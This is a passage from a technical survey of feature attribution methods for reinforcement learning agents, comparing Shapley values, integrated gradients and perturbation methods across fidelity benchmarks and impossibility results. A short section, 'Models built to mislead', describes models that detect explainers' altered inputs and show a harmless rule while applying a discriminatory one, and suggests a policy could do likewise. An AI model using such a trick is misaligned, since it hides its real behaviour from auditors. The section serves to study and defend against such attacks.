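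Some of these choices can't be varied independently. Integrated gradients evaluate the network at points between two complete observations, so they have no version of conditional removal. To isolate the effect of the path, the user therefore has to compare integrated gradients with Shapley values that use the same baselines.

Sarpong and Commey propose a similar protocol. Users first check that both methods explain the same output and divide it among the same features, then compare the removal rules and baselines, and then measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. They should report that the methods disagree only if all of these match. For Shapley values and integrated gradients, the remaining difference is then the path, as with $x_1^2 x_2$.

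### Are the methods just answering different questions?

Sarpong and Commey argue that most reported disagreement is of this kind. Their example is the function $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients splits the credit equally between the features when the baseline is $(0,0)$, but gives it all to $x_2$ when the baseline is $(1,0)$. Both answers are correct, because they explain changes from different starting points. They conclude that a disagreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same choices, such as the baseline, and otherwise reflects differences in those choices.

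The example is convincing, but the conclusion goes too far. Two exact calculations that make all the same choices must agree. When we know which choices differ, we can often learn something about the agent from the disagreement. In the table above, marginal and conditional removal give different results because height and velocity always change together in the visited states. Shapley values and expected gradients differ because the probability levels off as velocity rises. On the road-sign route, comparing the two removal rules showed that the distance predicted the vehicle's turn even though the policy ignored the distance.

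When explanation methods conflict, practitioners have little evidence for trusting one over another, according to Krishna and colleagues. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) repeats this complaint and proposes training models so that the methods agree more. Training an agent this way would change the policy the user wanted to explain, and methods that agree can still share the same mistake.

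A precise question often determines which target and removal rule to use. But neither the axioms nor most practical questions determine whether features should change together along a straight line or one at a time. The user can compute the attribution both ways and keep only the claims that hold in both. For the lander above, both results support the claim that velocity contributed more than height to the probability of firing, but they don't both support the claim that it contributed exactly three quarters.

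## How well do the attributions match what the agent relies on?

If two charts for the same lander disagree, nobody can tell by looking at the network which features it relied on. Researchers therefore test fidelity indirectly, by changing the features that a method ranks highly, or the network itself, and checking whether the agent's output or the attributions change as expected. Checking that the attributions add up to the right total isn't enough, because any method that satisfies completeness passes that check trivially, as Sarpong and Commey note.

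Two studies of game-playing agents reached opposite conclusions. In XRL-Bench, Xiong and colleagues found that integrated gradients and two SHAP variants generally did better than perturbation methods. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that hiding one feature at a time explained agents better than integrated gradients did. The studies used different tests, and each kind of test favours some methods over others.

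### Hiding features and adding noise

Two of XRL-Bench's four fidelity measures, AIM and AUM, hide features by setting them to zero. Suppose a method ranks vertical velocity first for a lander that fires its main engine. The AIM test sets the velocity to zero and checks whether the network still chooses the main engine, then repeats the check with the two highest-ranked features hidden, then three, and so on. AIM is the share of decisions that stay the same, summarised across these steps, so lower is better. AUM is calculated the same way but hides the lowest-ranked features first, so higher is better.

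The other two measures, PGI and PGU, add a little Gaussian noise instead:

$$\mathrm{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\bigr]$$

Here $x'$ is the observation with noise added to the $k$ highest-ranked features. PGU adds the noise to the $k$ lowest-ranked features. A good ranking has a high PGI and a low PGU.

On average, a random ranking would have equal AIM and AUM, and equal PGI and PGU, because its top three features would be no more important than its bottom three. A method therefore beats chance only if its AUM is higher than its AIM and its PGI is higher than its PGU.

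Xiong and colleagues trained one agent for each of six games. The agent for Dunk City Dynasty, the basketball game with 520 features, has a policy network, and the others estimate Q values. The recorded data range from 3,776 state-action pairs for Breakout to 219,392 for Lunar Lander. They applied seven methods to the four agents that receive lists of numbers, and five of those methods to the two agents that receive images. The first table gives AIM and AUM.

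| Method | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.21 / 0.89 | 0.12 / 0.69 | 0.13 / 0.96 | 0.33 / 0.57 | – | – |
| DeepSHAP | 0.34 / 0.49 | 0.19 / 0.66 | 0.38 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.16 / 0.63 | 0.11 / 0.16 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.20 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 / 0.52 | 0.20 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.84 | 0.61 / 0.51 | 0.29 / 0.65 | 0.13 / 0.17 |
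| SARFA | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.36 / 0.69 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.26 / 0.39 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| LIME | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.32 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | – | – |

The second gives PGI and PGU, which are in the units of each network's output and can't be compared between games.

| Method | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird | Breakout | Pong |
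|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.91 / 0.66 | 5.26 / 4.90 | 0.45 / 0.52 | 3.02 / 1.69 | – | – |
| DeepSHAP | 0.79 / 0.71 | 5.99 / 4.32 | 0.65 / 0.32 | 2.97 / 1.76 | 1.75 / 0.35 | 2.27 / 0.70 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.77 / 0.69 | 5.96 / 4.32 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 2.95 / 1.79 | 1.76 / 0.38 | 2.45 / 1.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.81 / 0.69 | 5.93 / 4.38 | 0.65 / 0.31 | 3.10 / 1.74 | 1.81 / 0.36 | 2.21 / 0.77 |
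| SARFA | 0.95 / 0.67 | 4.95 / 5.17 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 2.60 / 2.67 | 1.23 / 0.99 | 2.38 / 1.50 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.95 / 0.68 | 4.85 / 5.53 | 0.41 / 0.57 | 2.57 / 2.64 | 1.37 / 0.62 | 2.35 / 1.08 |
| LIME | 0.95 / 0.27 | 6.18 / 3.76 | 0.65 / 0.33 | 3.02 / 2.04 | – | – |

DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and integrated gradients get similar scores in most games. This is expected for GradientSHAP and integrated gradients, which are closely related. On Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, all three do clearly better than SARFA and perturbation saliency.

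The pattern reverses in Dunk City Dynasty, which has by far the most features of the four games with numerical observations. SARFA and perturbation saliency beat the three gradient-based methods there on AUM, PGI and PGU. LIME, which also works by perturbation, beats the gradient-based methods on all four measures, and has the best PGI and PGU on Lunar Lander too. The results therefore don't show that gradient-based methods are generally better than perturbation-based ones.

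In Flappy Bird, six of the seven methods have a higher AIM than AUM, which is worse than a random ranking would do. Xiong and colleagues point to an imbalance in the agent's actions, since it does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. In Pong, AUM is between 0.15 and 0.17 for all five methods. An agent that picked one of Pong's six actions at random would match 17% of the original decisions, so hiding even the lowest-ranked pixels seems to leave little of the original policy.

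The comparison also slightly favors the other methods over SARFA and perturbation saliency. Xiong and colleagues ranked features by both absolute and signed value, and reported whichever ranking scored better on each measure. SARFA and perturbation saliency produce only positive scores, so their two rankings are identical, while the other methods got the better of two results. PGI also rises when noise in a feature shifts every action's Q value by the same amount, even though the agent acts as before. SARFA gives such features low scores by design, which puts it at a further disadvantage on PGI.

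#### The benchmark's own contestant

TabularSHAP had the best score in seven of the eight comparisons on AIM and AUM. It also took only 0.003 seconds per explanation in Dunk City Dynasty, compared with about 10 seconds for GradientSHAP and LIME. But Xiong and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark, and TabularSHAP explains its surrogate trees instead of the agent's network.

On Cart Pole, TabularSHAP's AIM and AUM are excellent, at 0.13 and 0.96, but its PGI is lower than its PGU. This means that noise in the features it ranked lowest changed the network's output more than noise in those it ranked highest. Xiong and colleagues blame the uncertainty that random perturbation introduces.

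TabularSHAP's poor scores on PGI and PGU more likely come from a difference between what its trees learn and what those measures test, since other methods scored well on both. The trees learn to predict the agent's action, which is also all that AIM and AUM record. PGI and PGU measure changes in the network's Q values, which the trees never learn. TabularSHAP may therefore be good at identifying the features that determine the action but poor at identifying those that change the predicted return.

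Users of a surrogate can measure how well it imitates the agent. *ReShap* does this by calculating the share of states in which both choose the same action. But even a surrogate that imitates the agent perfectly could rely on different features, as in the example of the vehicle's arrow and distance. Users therefore still need to test the attributions on the agent itself.

### Stability under small changes

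XRL-Bench's fifth measure, relative input stability (RIS), compares the attributions $e_x$ for an observation with the attributions $e_{x'}$ for a slightly altered one:

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'}\frac{\bigl\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \bigr\rVert_p}{\max\bigl(\lVert (x - x')/x \rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\bigr)}$$

If changing only one feature, by 2%, changes only one attribution, by 10%, the ratio is 5. RIS is the largest such ratio among the nearby observations. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A lower RIS means the attributions are more stable.

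On Lunar Lander, DeepSHAP and TabularSHAP scored 2.6, integrated gradients 2.8, LIME 2.9, GradientSHAP 3.1, perturbation saliency 4.9 and SARFA 6.4. On Pong, DeepSHAP scored 0.04 and GradientSHAP scored 5.49, the worst of the five methods. GradientSHAP draws its baselines at random, so part of its score may be sampling error rather than a response to the altered frame.

Stability is a weak sign of fidelity. A method that gave every observation the same attributions would have a perfect RIS of zero. If an agent switches rules abruptly when a leg touches the ground, faithful attributions should also change abruptly. The formula also divides by the original attribution, so a negligible share that grows from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as a 200% change.

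### Randomising the network's weights

An attribution that describes what an agent has learned should change when the agent's learned weights are replaced with random ones. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, by Huber, Limmer and André, tests this by replacing the weights one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and comparing the new saliency map with the original after each step. If the two still look alike, the map can't depend much on the weights that were replaced.

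Huber and colleagues tested five perturbation methods on deep Q-network agents for Ms Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. The methods were LIME, SARFA, Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, occlusion and RISE. Occlusion covers one square patch at a time, and RISE averages the agent's output over many random masks. Most of the maps changed substantially.

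The blurring method was the main exception, because its maps barely changed when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer. That layer turns the network's internal activity into a value for each action, so a map of the agent's decision should depend on it. The cause was the method's formula, which adds up squared changes over all actions. When they measured changes for only the chosen action, the maps depended on the output layer much more. Replacing the blur with black patches made little difference.

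LIME's maps also stayed similar on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares edges. LIME divides the frame into the same regions before and after the weights change, so the edges between regions remain even if the scores change. Integrated gradients with a black baseline could produce a similar artefact, because it would leave every black pixel blank for both a trained and a random network.

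Failing this test is a good reason to distrust a method once such artefacts are ruled out, but passing it is only weak evidence that the attributions are correct, since wrong attributions can also depend on the weights.

### Uncovering the frame

Huber and colleagues also ran an insertion test, which works in the opposite direction from AIM. It starts with a fully hidden frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is good, the agent's output for its original action should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. They ran the test on both the Q value and the advantage, hiding pixels with either black or random values.

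The best-scoring method depended on the target. With black pixels in Ms Pac-Man, occlusion scored 3.08 and SARFA 0.83 for the Q value, but for the advantage SARFA scored 1.70 and occlusion 1.23. SARFA's maps never marked the game score, which helps predict the return but has little bearing on the next move.

How the test hid the pixels mattered even more, as the results for Ms Pac-Man show.

| Map | Target | Test with black pixels | Test with random pixels |
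|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | Q value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | Q value | close to a random map | 2.98 |
| Random map | Q value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA with black patches | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurred patches | Advantage | close to a random map | 1.12 |
| Random map | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Each method scored well when it hid pixels in a similar way to the test, and badly otherwise. Huber and colleagues searched 4,918 combinations of settings for ones that worked in every version of the test, and found none. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all the methods at their original settings when the target was the advantage and the test used random pixels. The scores also varied greatly between states, and their standard deviation was often larger than their average.

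The study didn't test SHAP or integrated gradients, so its rankings don't apply to them, but two of its lessons do. First, a fidelity test must use the same target as the attributions, because a method that correctly explains a Q value can fail a test of the advantage. Second, any method that replaces features may do well only on tests that replace them in the same way.

### Rebuilding the action from the attributions

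Chen and colleagues tested whether the attributions contain enough information to reconstruct the agent's actions. For each feature, such as a food pellet in Pac-Man, they computed an attribution for every action and assigned the feature to the action with the highest one. A pellet north of Pac-Man would ideally be assigned to "go north". Each feature then counted as a vote for its assigned action, with more weight given to features closer to Pac-Man. The agreement score is the share of frames in which the winning action is the one the agent chose.

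The comparison covered five methods on a simplified Pac-Man, where the agent receives grids of zeros and ones marking where everything is, and on three Atari games, where it receives images. It used 7,419 frames from the simplified game and 6,000 from each Atari game. The scores below use weights that decrease exponentially with squared distance.

| Game | Hiding one feature | SARFA | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
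|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pac-Man | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Space Invaders | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Breakout | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The simplified Pac-Man has four actions, so random guesses would agree in 25% of frames, and integrated gradients did little better. In a second version, only features within a fixed distance counted toward the vote, and Chen and colleagues chose the distance that gave each method its best score. Integrated gradients stayed at 0.30 in the simplified game but reached 0.32 in Ms Pac-Man and 0.38 in Breakout. Hiding one feature scored 0.40 and 0.46 in those two games.

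The baseline probably explains much of that gap. Chen and colleagues used all zeros and acknowledge that this isn't a meaningful state in these games. In the simplified game, the all-zeros baseline is a maze without Pac-Man, and the path from it to the observation passes through boards on which everything is partly present. Hiding one pellet, however, produces a board that the network often receives during play, just after Pac-Man has eaten a pellet.

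The voting rule can also turn correct attributions into the wrong action, because it ignores their size. Suppose a ghost adds 0.5 to the probability of going west, and three equally distant pellets each add 0.02 to the probability of going north. The agent goes west, but north wins the vote three to one. The Pac-Man scores above leave out the ghosts and count only the food.

The distance weights narrow the test further. If distance is measured in grid squares, a pellet next to Pac-Man has a weight of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, about twenty times the weight of a pellet two squares away ($e^{-4} \approx 0.02$). The score then depends almost entirely on whether a method assigns the nearest pellets to the right direction.

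The study is good evidence against using integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline on grids like these. It doesn't establish how well they would work with visited states as baselines. It also didn't test Shapley values, although it used a related measure. Hiding one feature measures its contribution when all the others are known, which is one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages.

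### When the test and the method share a baseline

The earlier forecast of capital from two investments shows how the choice of test can favour one method over another. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero rank the larger investment first, and their ranking scores better on a test that masks with zeros. If the test instead adds equally small amounts of noise to both investments, the noise in the smaller one changes the forecast more, so the plain gradient's ranking scores better.

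Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this for linear models, using the deletion test. The test hides features in order of rank, and a method scores better the faster the output falls. When the test replaces features with zeros, the best possible methods are input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. When it adds uniform noise instead, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

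XRL-Bench uses zeros in its AIM and AUM tests and noise in its PGI and PGU tests, so a method can do well on one pair and badly on the other even if its calculations are correct.

Using the same baseline for integrated gradients and the masking test also hides a flaw in integrated gradients. With a baseline of zero, a level lander's angle gets an attribution of zero, even if the agent keeps the engines off because the craft is level. The test doesn't reveal this mistake, because replacing the angle with zero changes nothing. A method that compares the craft with tilted ones would correctly rank the angle first, but the test would count this as an error.

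Picard and colleagues applied more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 photographs classified by one network. They also found that the ranking of methods under the deletion test changed greatly with what replaced the deleted pixels. Rankings under the insertion test were steadier, but that was because the test mostly measured which method made a blank image look normal soonest. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network was trained on. Huber and colleagues' insertion test also starts from a hidden frame, so it has the same weakness.

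Impossible states can make good and bad rankings look alike. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested attributions for a network that classifies breast scans. When they blacked out image patches, the attribution method Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 of a random ranking (lower is better). When they instead removed the patches from the network's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. This kind of removal works only for transformers, which process an image as separate patches, so it can't be used on the convolutional networks in the Atari studies.

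*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) gives another example of a test that doesn't distinguish between rankings. It reports a fidelity score of about 0.62 for an ensemble of trees whether the test removed the top 3 features or the top 82, and whether SHAP or LIME had ranked them. Without a random ranking for comparison, a user might take 0.62 as a sign of moderate fidelity.

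No choice of replacement is neutral. For the lander, values from visited states would be more realistic than zeros, but they would favour Shapley values with marginal removal, which uses the same replacements. Picard and colleagues suggest generating an image that produces no activity in the network's last hidden layer. This gave a better compromise for their image classifiers, but it is unclear what such an observation would mean for a lander. A user can at least run the test with several replacements and trust only the differences between methods that appear with all of them.

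Most of these tests also provide little evidence about whether the signs are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. For a linear predictor, where SHAP and integrated gradients coincide, the size of the attributions correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effects, but their signed values correlated at −0.05 with the direction of the effects, which is no better than chance. The study didn't involve reinforcement learning agents, but its results are a reason to test signs separately before concluding that a feature made an action less likely.

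### Agents that have practised with hidden features

Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided unfamiliar inputs by training agents to play Connect Four with missing information. During training, they hid the colours of up to half the pieces on the board, chosen at random. The agent could still tell which squares were occupied, so it always knew the legal moves.

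The researchers then compared attribution methods by playing them against each other. At each turn, a method scored the pieces by their importance to the move the agent would make with full information. The agent then chose its actual move seeing only the colours of the highest-scoring half of the pieces. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games. The best methods were DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method), and an optimiser that searched directly for pieces that preserved the agent's move. The plain gradient was weaker, and SmoothGrad came last.

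Connect Four also has positions where the correct attribution is roughly known. When the agent makes a winning move, the three pieces already in the line should matter most. In 500 such positions, DeepSHAP and even the plain gradient identified these pieces much more often than the Shapley values Wäldchen and colleagues estimated from about 26,500 samples.

This result doesn't show that Shapley values are the wrong quantity to compute, because they also average over coalitions with few known colours, for which the agent's output was essentially random. This was true even for an agent whose training had included such coalitions, since training did little to encourage sensible output when the agent had almost no information. Stopping at half the colours gave better results, finding at least two of the three pieces in at least 75% of the positions.

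The tournament's results also come from an unusual agent, one trained to play even when the colours are hidden. With full information, it won 79% of its games against one search-based opponent, while an agent trained only on full boards won 97%. A method that explains the first agent well may do worse on the second.

### From one action to the whole episode

AIM and AUM weight every decision equally. Suppose hiding some features changes only 9 of a lander's 300 actions. The action stays the same 97% of the time, but if the nine changes come during the final braking burn, the craft crashes. In Seaquest, many changed actions would barely lower the score.

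Cheng and colleagues describe a test that measures these consequences. The user hides the features that a method ranks highest, lets the agent act, and compares its performance with the unaltered agent's. Hiding the lowest-ranked features should make little difference. For the lander, the user would hide the highest-ranked features at every step of an episode and record how much the return falls. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of that fall comes from giving the network strange inputs.

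The loss of return is a fair test of outcome attributions but can mislead for behaviour attributions. In two-letter Mastermind, for example, hiding the empty bottom row could change the agent's first guess without lowering its expected return, even though the row rightly receives a large behaviour attribution. In long episodes, early mistakes also take the agent into states it would never otherwise visit, so the loss of return partly reflects how well it recovers.

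Newer benchmarks test longer stretches of behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deletes the 3 or 10 actions with the highest Shapley values from a simulated crisis, generates a new course of events, and measures how far the final risk falls:

$$\frac{R_T(\tau) - R_T(\tau^{\text{del}})}{R_T(\tau)}$$

Here $R_T(\tau)$ is the final risk in the original course of events and $R_T(\tau^{\text{del}})$ is the final risk after the deletions. The Shapley method did better than the alternatives, which include asking a language model for the scores. The players in this method are actions rather than observation features, but the same procedure would work for features.

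*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces a benchmark built on Crafter, an open-world survival game. The benchmark uses three policies trained with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of a policy and must predict what that policy will do in a state it hasn't seen. Using different policies for the same game makes it harder for the language model to succeed by general knowledge alone, though the score still depends on how well it reasons. The benchmark treats SHAP attributions as useful but possibly noisy evidence, and its verification relies on methods that edit the state and rerun the policy.

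## Does a high attribution show how the agent would act if the feature changed?

An attribution gives a feature's share of the difference between the present output and a reference output, so a high attribution does not show how the agent would act if the feature changed. Suppose a lander's descent speed has a correct attribution of +0.6 for firing the main engine. A slightly faster descent could still make the agent less likely to fire. Sarpong and Commey describe mistaking attributions for the effects of changing a feature as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

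### One attribution, opposite policies

The problem appears even with one feature. Suppose a policy observes only the descent speed $v$, scaled from 0 to 1, and the user explains its output at $v = 0.6$ with a baseline of 0. Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here, because both must assign the single feature the whole difference between the outputs at $v = 0.6$ and $v = 0$. The table shows four invented policies.

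| Policy | Probability of firing at $v=0$ | At $v=0.5$ | At $v=0.6$ | At $v=0.7$ | Attribution of $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the craft falls a little faster, policy A is more likely to fire, policy B is less likely, and policy C doesn't react. All three have the same attribution. Policy D reacts to small changes exactly as A does, but its attribution is zero.

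An attribution's sign can mislead even when the output is linear. With marginal removal, a feature's attribution is then its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. If height has a positive coefficient and the craft is lower than average, height gets a negative attribution, even though lifting the craft would raise the output. The user can recover the coefficient by dividing the attribution by the difference, but no such correction exists for the four policies above.

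### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same thing can happen at any observation and for a wide range of models. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with marginal removal meet both conditions.

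The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that some of the baselines lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It further assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and follow straight lines outside it. Moderately sized networks of rectified linear units can represent such functions.

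The user's task is to tell two behaviours apart, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls, by looking only at the attributions. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second. Each is the lowest such probability over all models with that behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

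Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof builds a model that depends on one feature $j$. Near the observation, it follows the chosen behaviour $g$. Elsewhere it follows a straight line whose slope is still open. By completeness and linearity, the feature's attribution is

$$\phi_j = g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

where $f_j$ is the whole function and $X_j$ is the feature's value in a random baseline. Changing the slope changes the average but nothing near the observation, so the right slope produces any attribution one likes. One can therefore build a rising model and a falling model with identical attributions. Any rule for reading the attributions must give the same answer for both.

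This is a worst-case result, and a trained network may not resemble the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain them at $x = 1$. They calculate that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases. However, the calculation is valid only if the baselines average zero, and their statement of the result omits this condition. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.8, which satisfies the stated conditions, the signs differ in only about 2% of cases. A baseline close to the observation makes the attribution a better guide to small changes, because the function has less room to curve between the two points.

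### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular datasets, including wine, credit and chess data, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 examples with each.

The first task was recourse, which means finding out whether to raise or lower a feature to get a higher output. The second was finding spurious features, tested by checking whether changing a feature makes the output vary more than in 80% of comparison cases. In both tasks, the correct answer came from varying the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recording the output. The test compared a threshold with the attribution itself for recourse and with its absolute value for spurious features.

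SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but no better than guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the tabular networks were simple enough for a local slope to describe them well.

The recourse test put the two methods at an unnecessary disadvantage, though. It used the raw attribution, which gives the wrong direction, even in a linear model, for any feature below its reference value. Dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from its reference value would fix this. Consistent with this explanation, integrated gradients generally did better with a baseline of minimum values, which no feature can fall below, than with a baseline of average values. The theorem holds with or without this division, because it covers every way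 of reading the attributions.

### Does the result apply to policies?

A network that receives continuous positions and velocities meets the theorem's main conditions if the target is a value estimate or a logit. The case is less clear for action probabilities, because they must stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some of the steep lines in the proof. However, all four policies in the table stay within those limits.

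Bilodeau and colleagues leave to future work conditional removal, which isn't linear in their sense because it can give credit to a feature the policy ignores. The road sign example shows that it still has the same weakness. When the sign reads right and 10 miles, direction and distance each get 0.25, whatever the vehicle would do if the arrow pointed left.

Marginal removal uses that response but combines it with others. Suppose one vehicle turns right if either the arrow or the distance points to a right turn, and another turns right only if both do. Marginal removal again gives direction and distance 0.25 each for both vehicles. But if someone turns the arrow round and leaves the distance at 10 miles, the first vehicle still turns right and the second turns left. Marginal removal does intervene on the policy's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues argued, but a Shapley value averages many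 such interventions, and the user can't recover the effect of any single one from the average.

The study did not test reinforcement learning agents, so it is still unknown how often attributions mislead about a trained policy. But the theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not guarantee that an attribution correctly indicates how the agent would act if the feature changed.

### When the top-ranked feature changes nothing

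Shapley values can also rank features in the wrong order for predicting the effect of a change. For example, a controller might fire a corrective burst if a safety lock is off and exactly one of three sensors reports a fault. When the lock is off and no sensor reports a fault, the controller does nothing. Switching the lock on would not change that, but a fault in any one sensor would trigger the burst. Yet if all 16 combinations of lock and sensor states are equally common, the lock has the largest attribution, with a Shapley value of +0.172 compared with −0.120 for each sensor.

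The lock's credit comes from coalitions in which at least one sensor's reading is hidden. In those coalitions, learning that the lock is off makes a burst more likely. Once all three readings are known, the lock adds nothing.

The controller has the same logic as a decision tree in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, by Marques-Silva and Huang. They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. For 62% of the functions, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. Counting by functions overstates how common the problem is, since each function has 16 inputs. This misranking occurred in about 10% of all function-input pairs, and an irrelevant feature outranked every other feature in about 0.2%.

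*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misranking can occur with any number of yes-or-no features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the critics have since found similar cases in regression models and in continuous and differentiable ones.

The same group has also responded to its earlier verdict that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explanation. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attribute the known failures entirely to the characteristic function. They keep the Shapley formula but replace the usual characteristic function, the expected output, with functions based on whether the output stays the same. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses this approach with a characteristic function modelled on those of game theory, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes other measures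 derived from the Shapley value.

A simple version gives a coalition the value 1 if its features guarantee the present decision and 0 otherwise. For the controller, only the three sensor readings together guarantee that there is no burst, so each sensor gets 1/3 and the lock gets 0, which is a clear improvement.

But even this version doesn't show what a particular change would do. Suppose a second controller fires only if the lock is off and at least two sensors report faults. Any two fault-free readings guarantee no burst, and by symmetry each sensor again gets 1/3. The scores are the same for both controllers, although a single fault triggers the first and not the second.

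### Models built to mislead

Someone can also deliberately build a model whose attributions misrepresent its behaviour. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes how to build a classifier that misleads explanation methods that work by altering inputs. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) explains that many of the altered inputs look unlike real data. The builder can therefore train a second classifier to recognise them. The finished model applies one rule, which may be highly discriminatory, to real cases and a harmless rule to the altered ones, so the explanation describes the harmless rule.

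A policy could use the same trick by checking for observations that marginal removal produces but a real descent doesn't, such as a leg touching the ground while the craft is in mid-air.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) offers a defence that detects the attack from anomalies in the model's responses and then makes the explanation more faithful. The defence reduced the attack's effect on several real datasets. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because its altered inputs are more realistic. A policy's responses to impossible observations can be misleading even when its developer has no wish to deceive anyone.

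### Asking the policy directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define what they want to find out and then query the model itself. Running each of the four policies in the table at $v = 0.5$ and $v = 0.7$ is enough to tell A, B and C apart.

They also show when random queries can reliably detect whether the output depends on a feature. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, any effect of a given size must extend over a range of values, and enough random queries will hit that range. In their example, ten features each vary by 5%, and the user wants to detect a change of at least 1% in the output. About 20,000 queries find such a change more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A dozen queries would be enough for one feature, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. The user must also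 know the limit on the rate of change, which is often hard to establish for a large network.

### Editing the game to test an explanation

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, directly tested agents that play Atari games. They first surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps and found 11 papers that made 46 claims about agents based on them. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but researchers had tested only three with further experiments. Some were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

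Atrey and colleagues restated three popular kinds of claim based on saliency maps so that an experiment could refute them. Each restated claim includes the highlighted objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and how the agent should behave as a result. They then edited the game state in Toybox, a set of Atari games rebuilt to allow such edits, and made three types of saliency map before and after each edit. They didn't test Shapley values or integrated gradients.

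The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims the ball at tunnels in the wall of bricks. The map seemed to support this because it strongly highlighted the area around a tunnel. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, moving the tunnel sideways should have moved the highlight with it. Instead, the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't preserve the highlight either. The original map may have been accurate for its own frame, but it didn't justify the claim about all tunnels.

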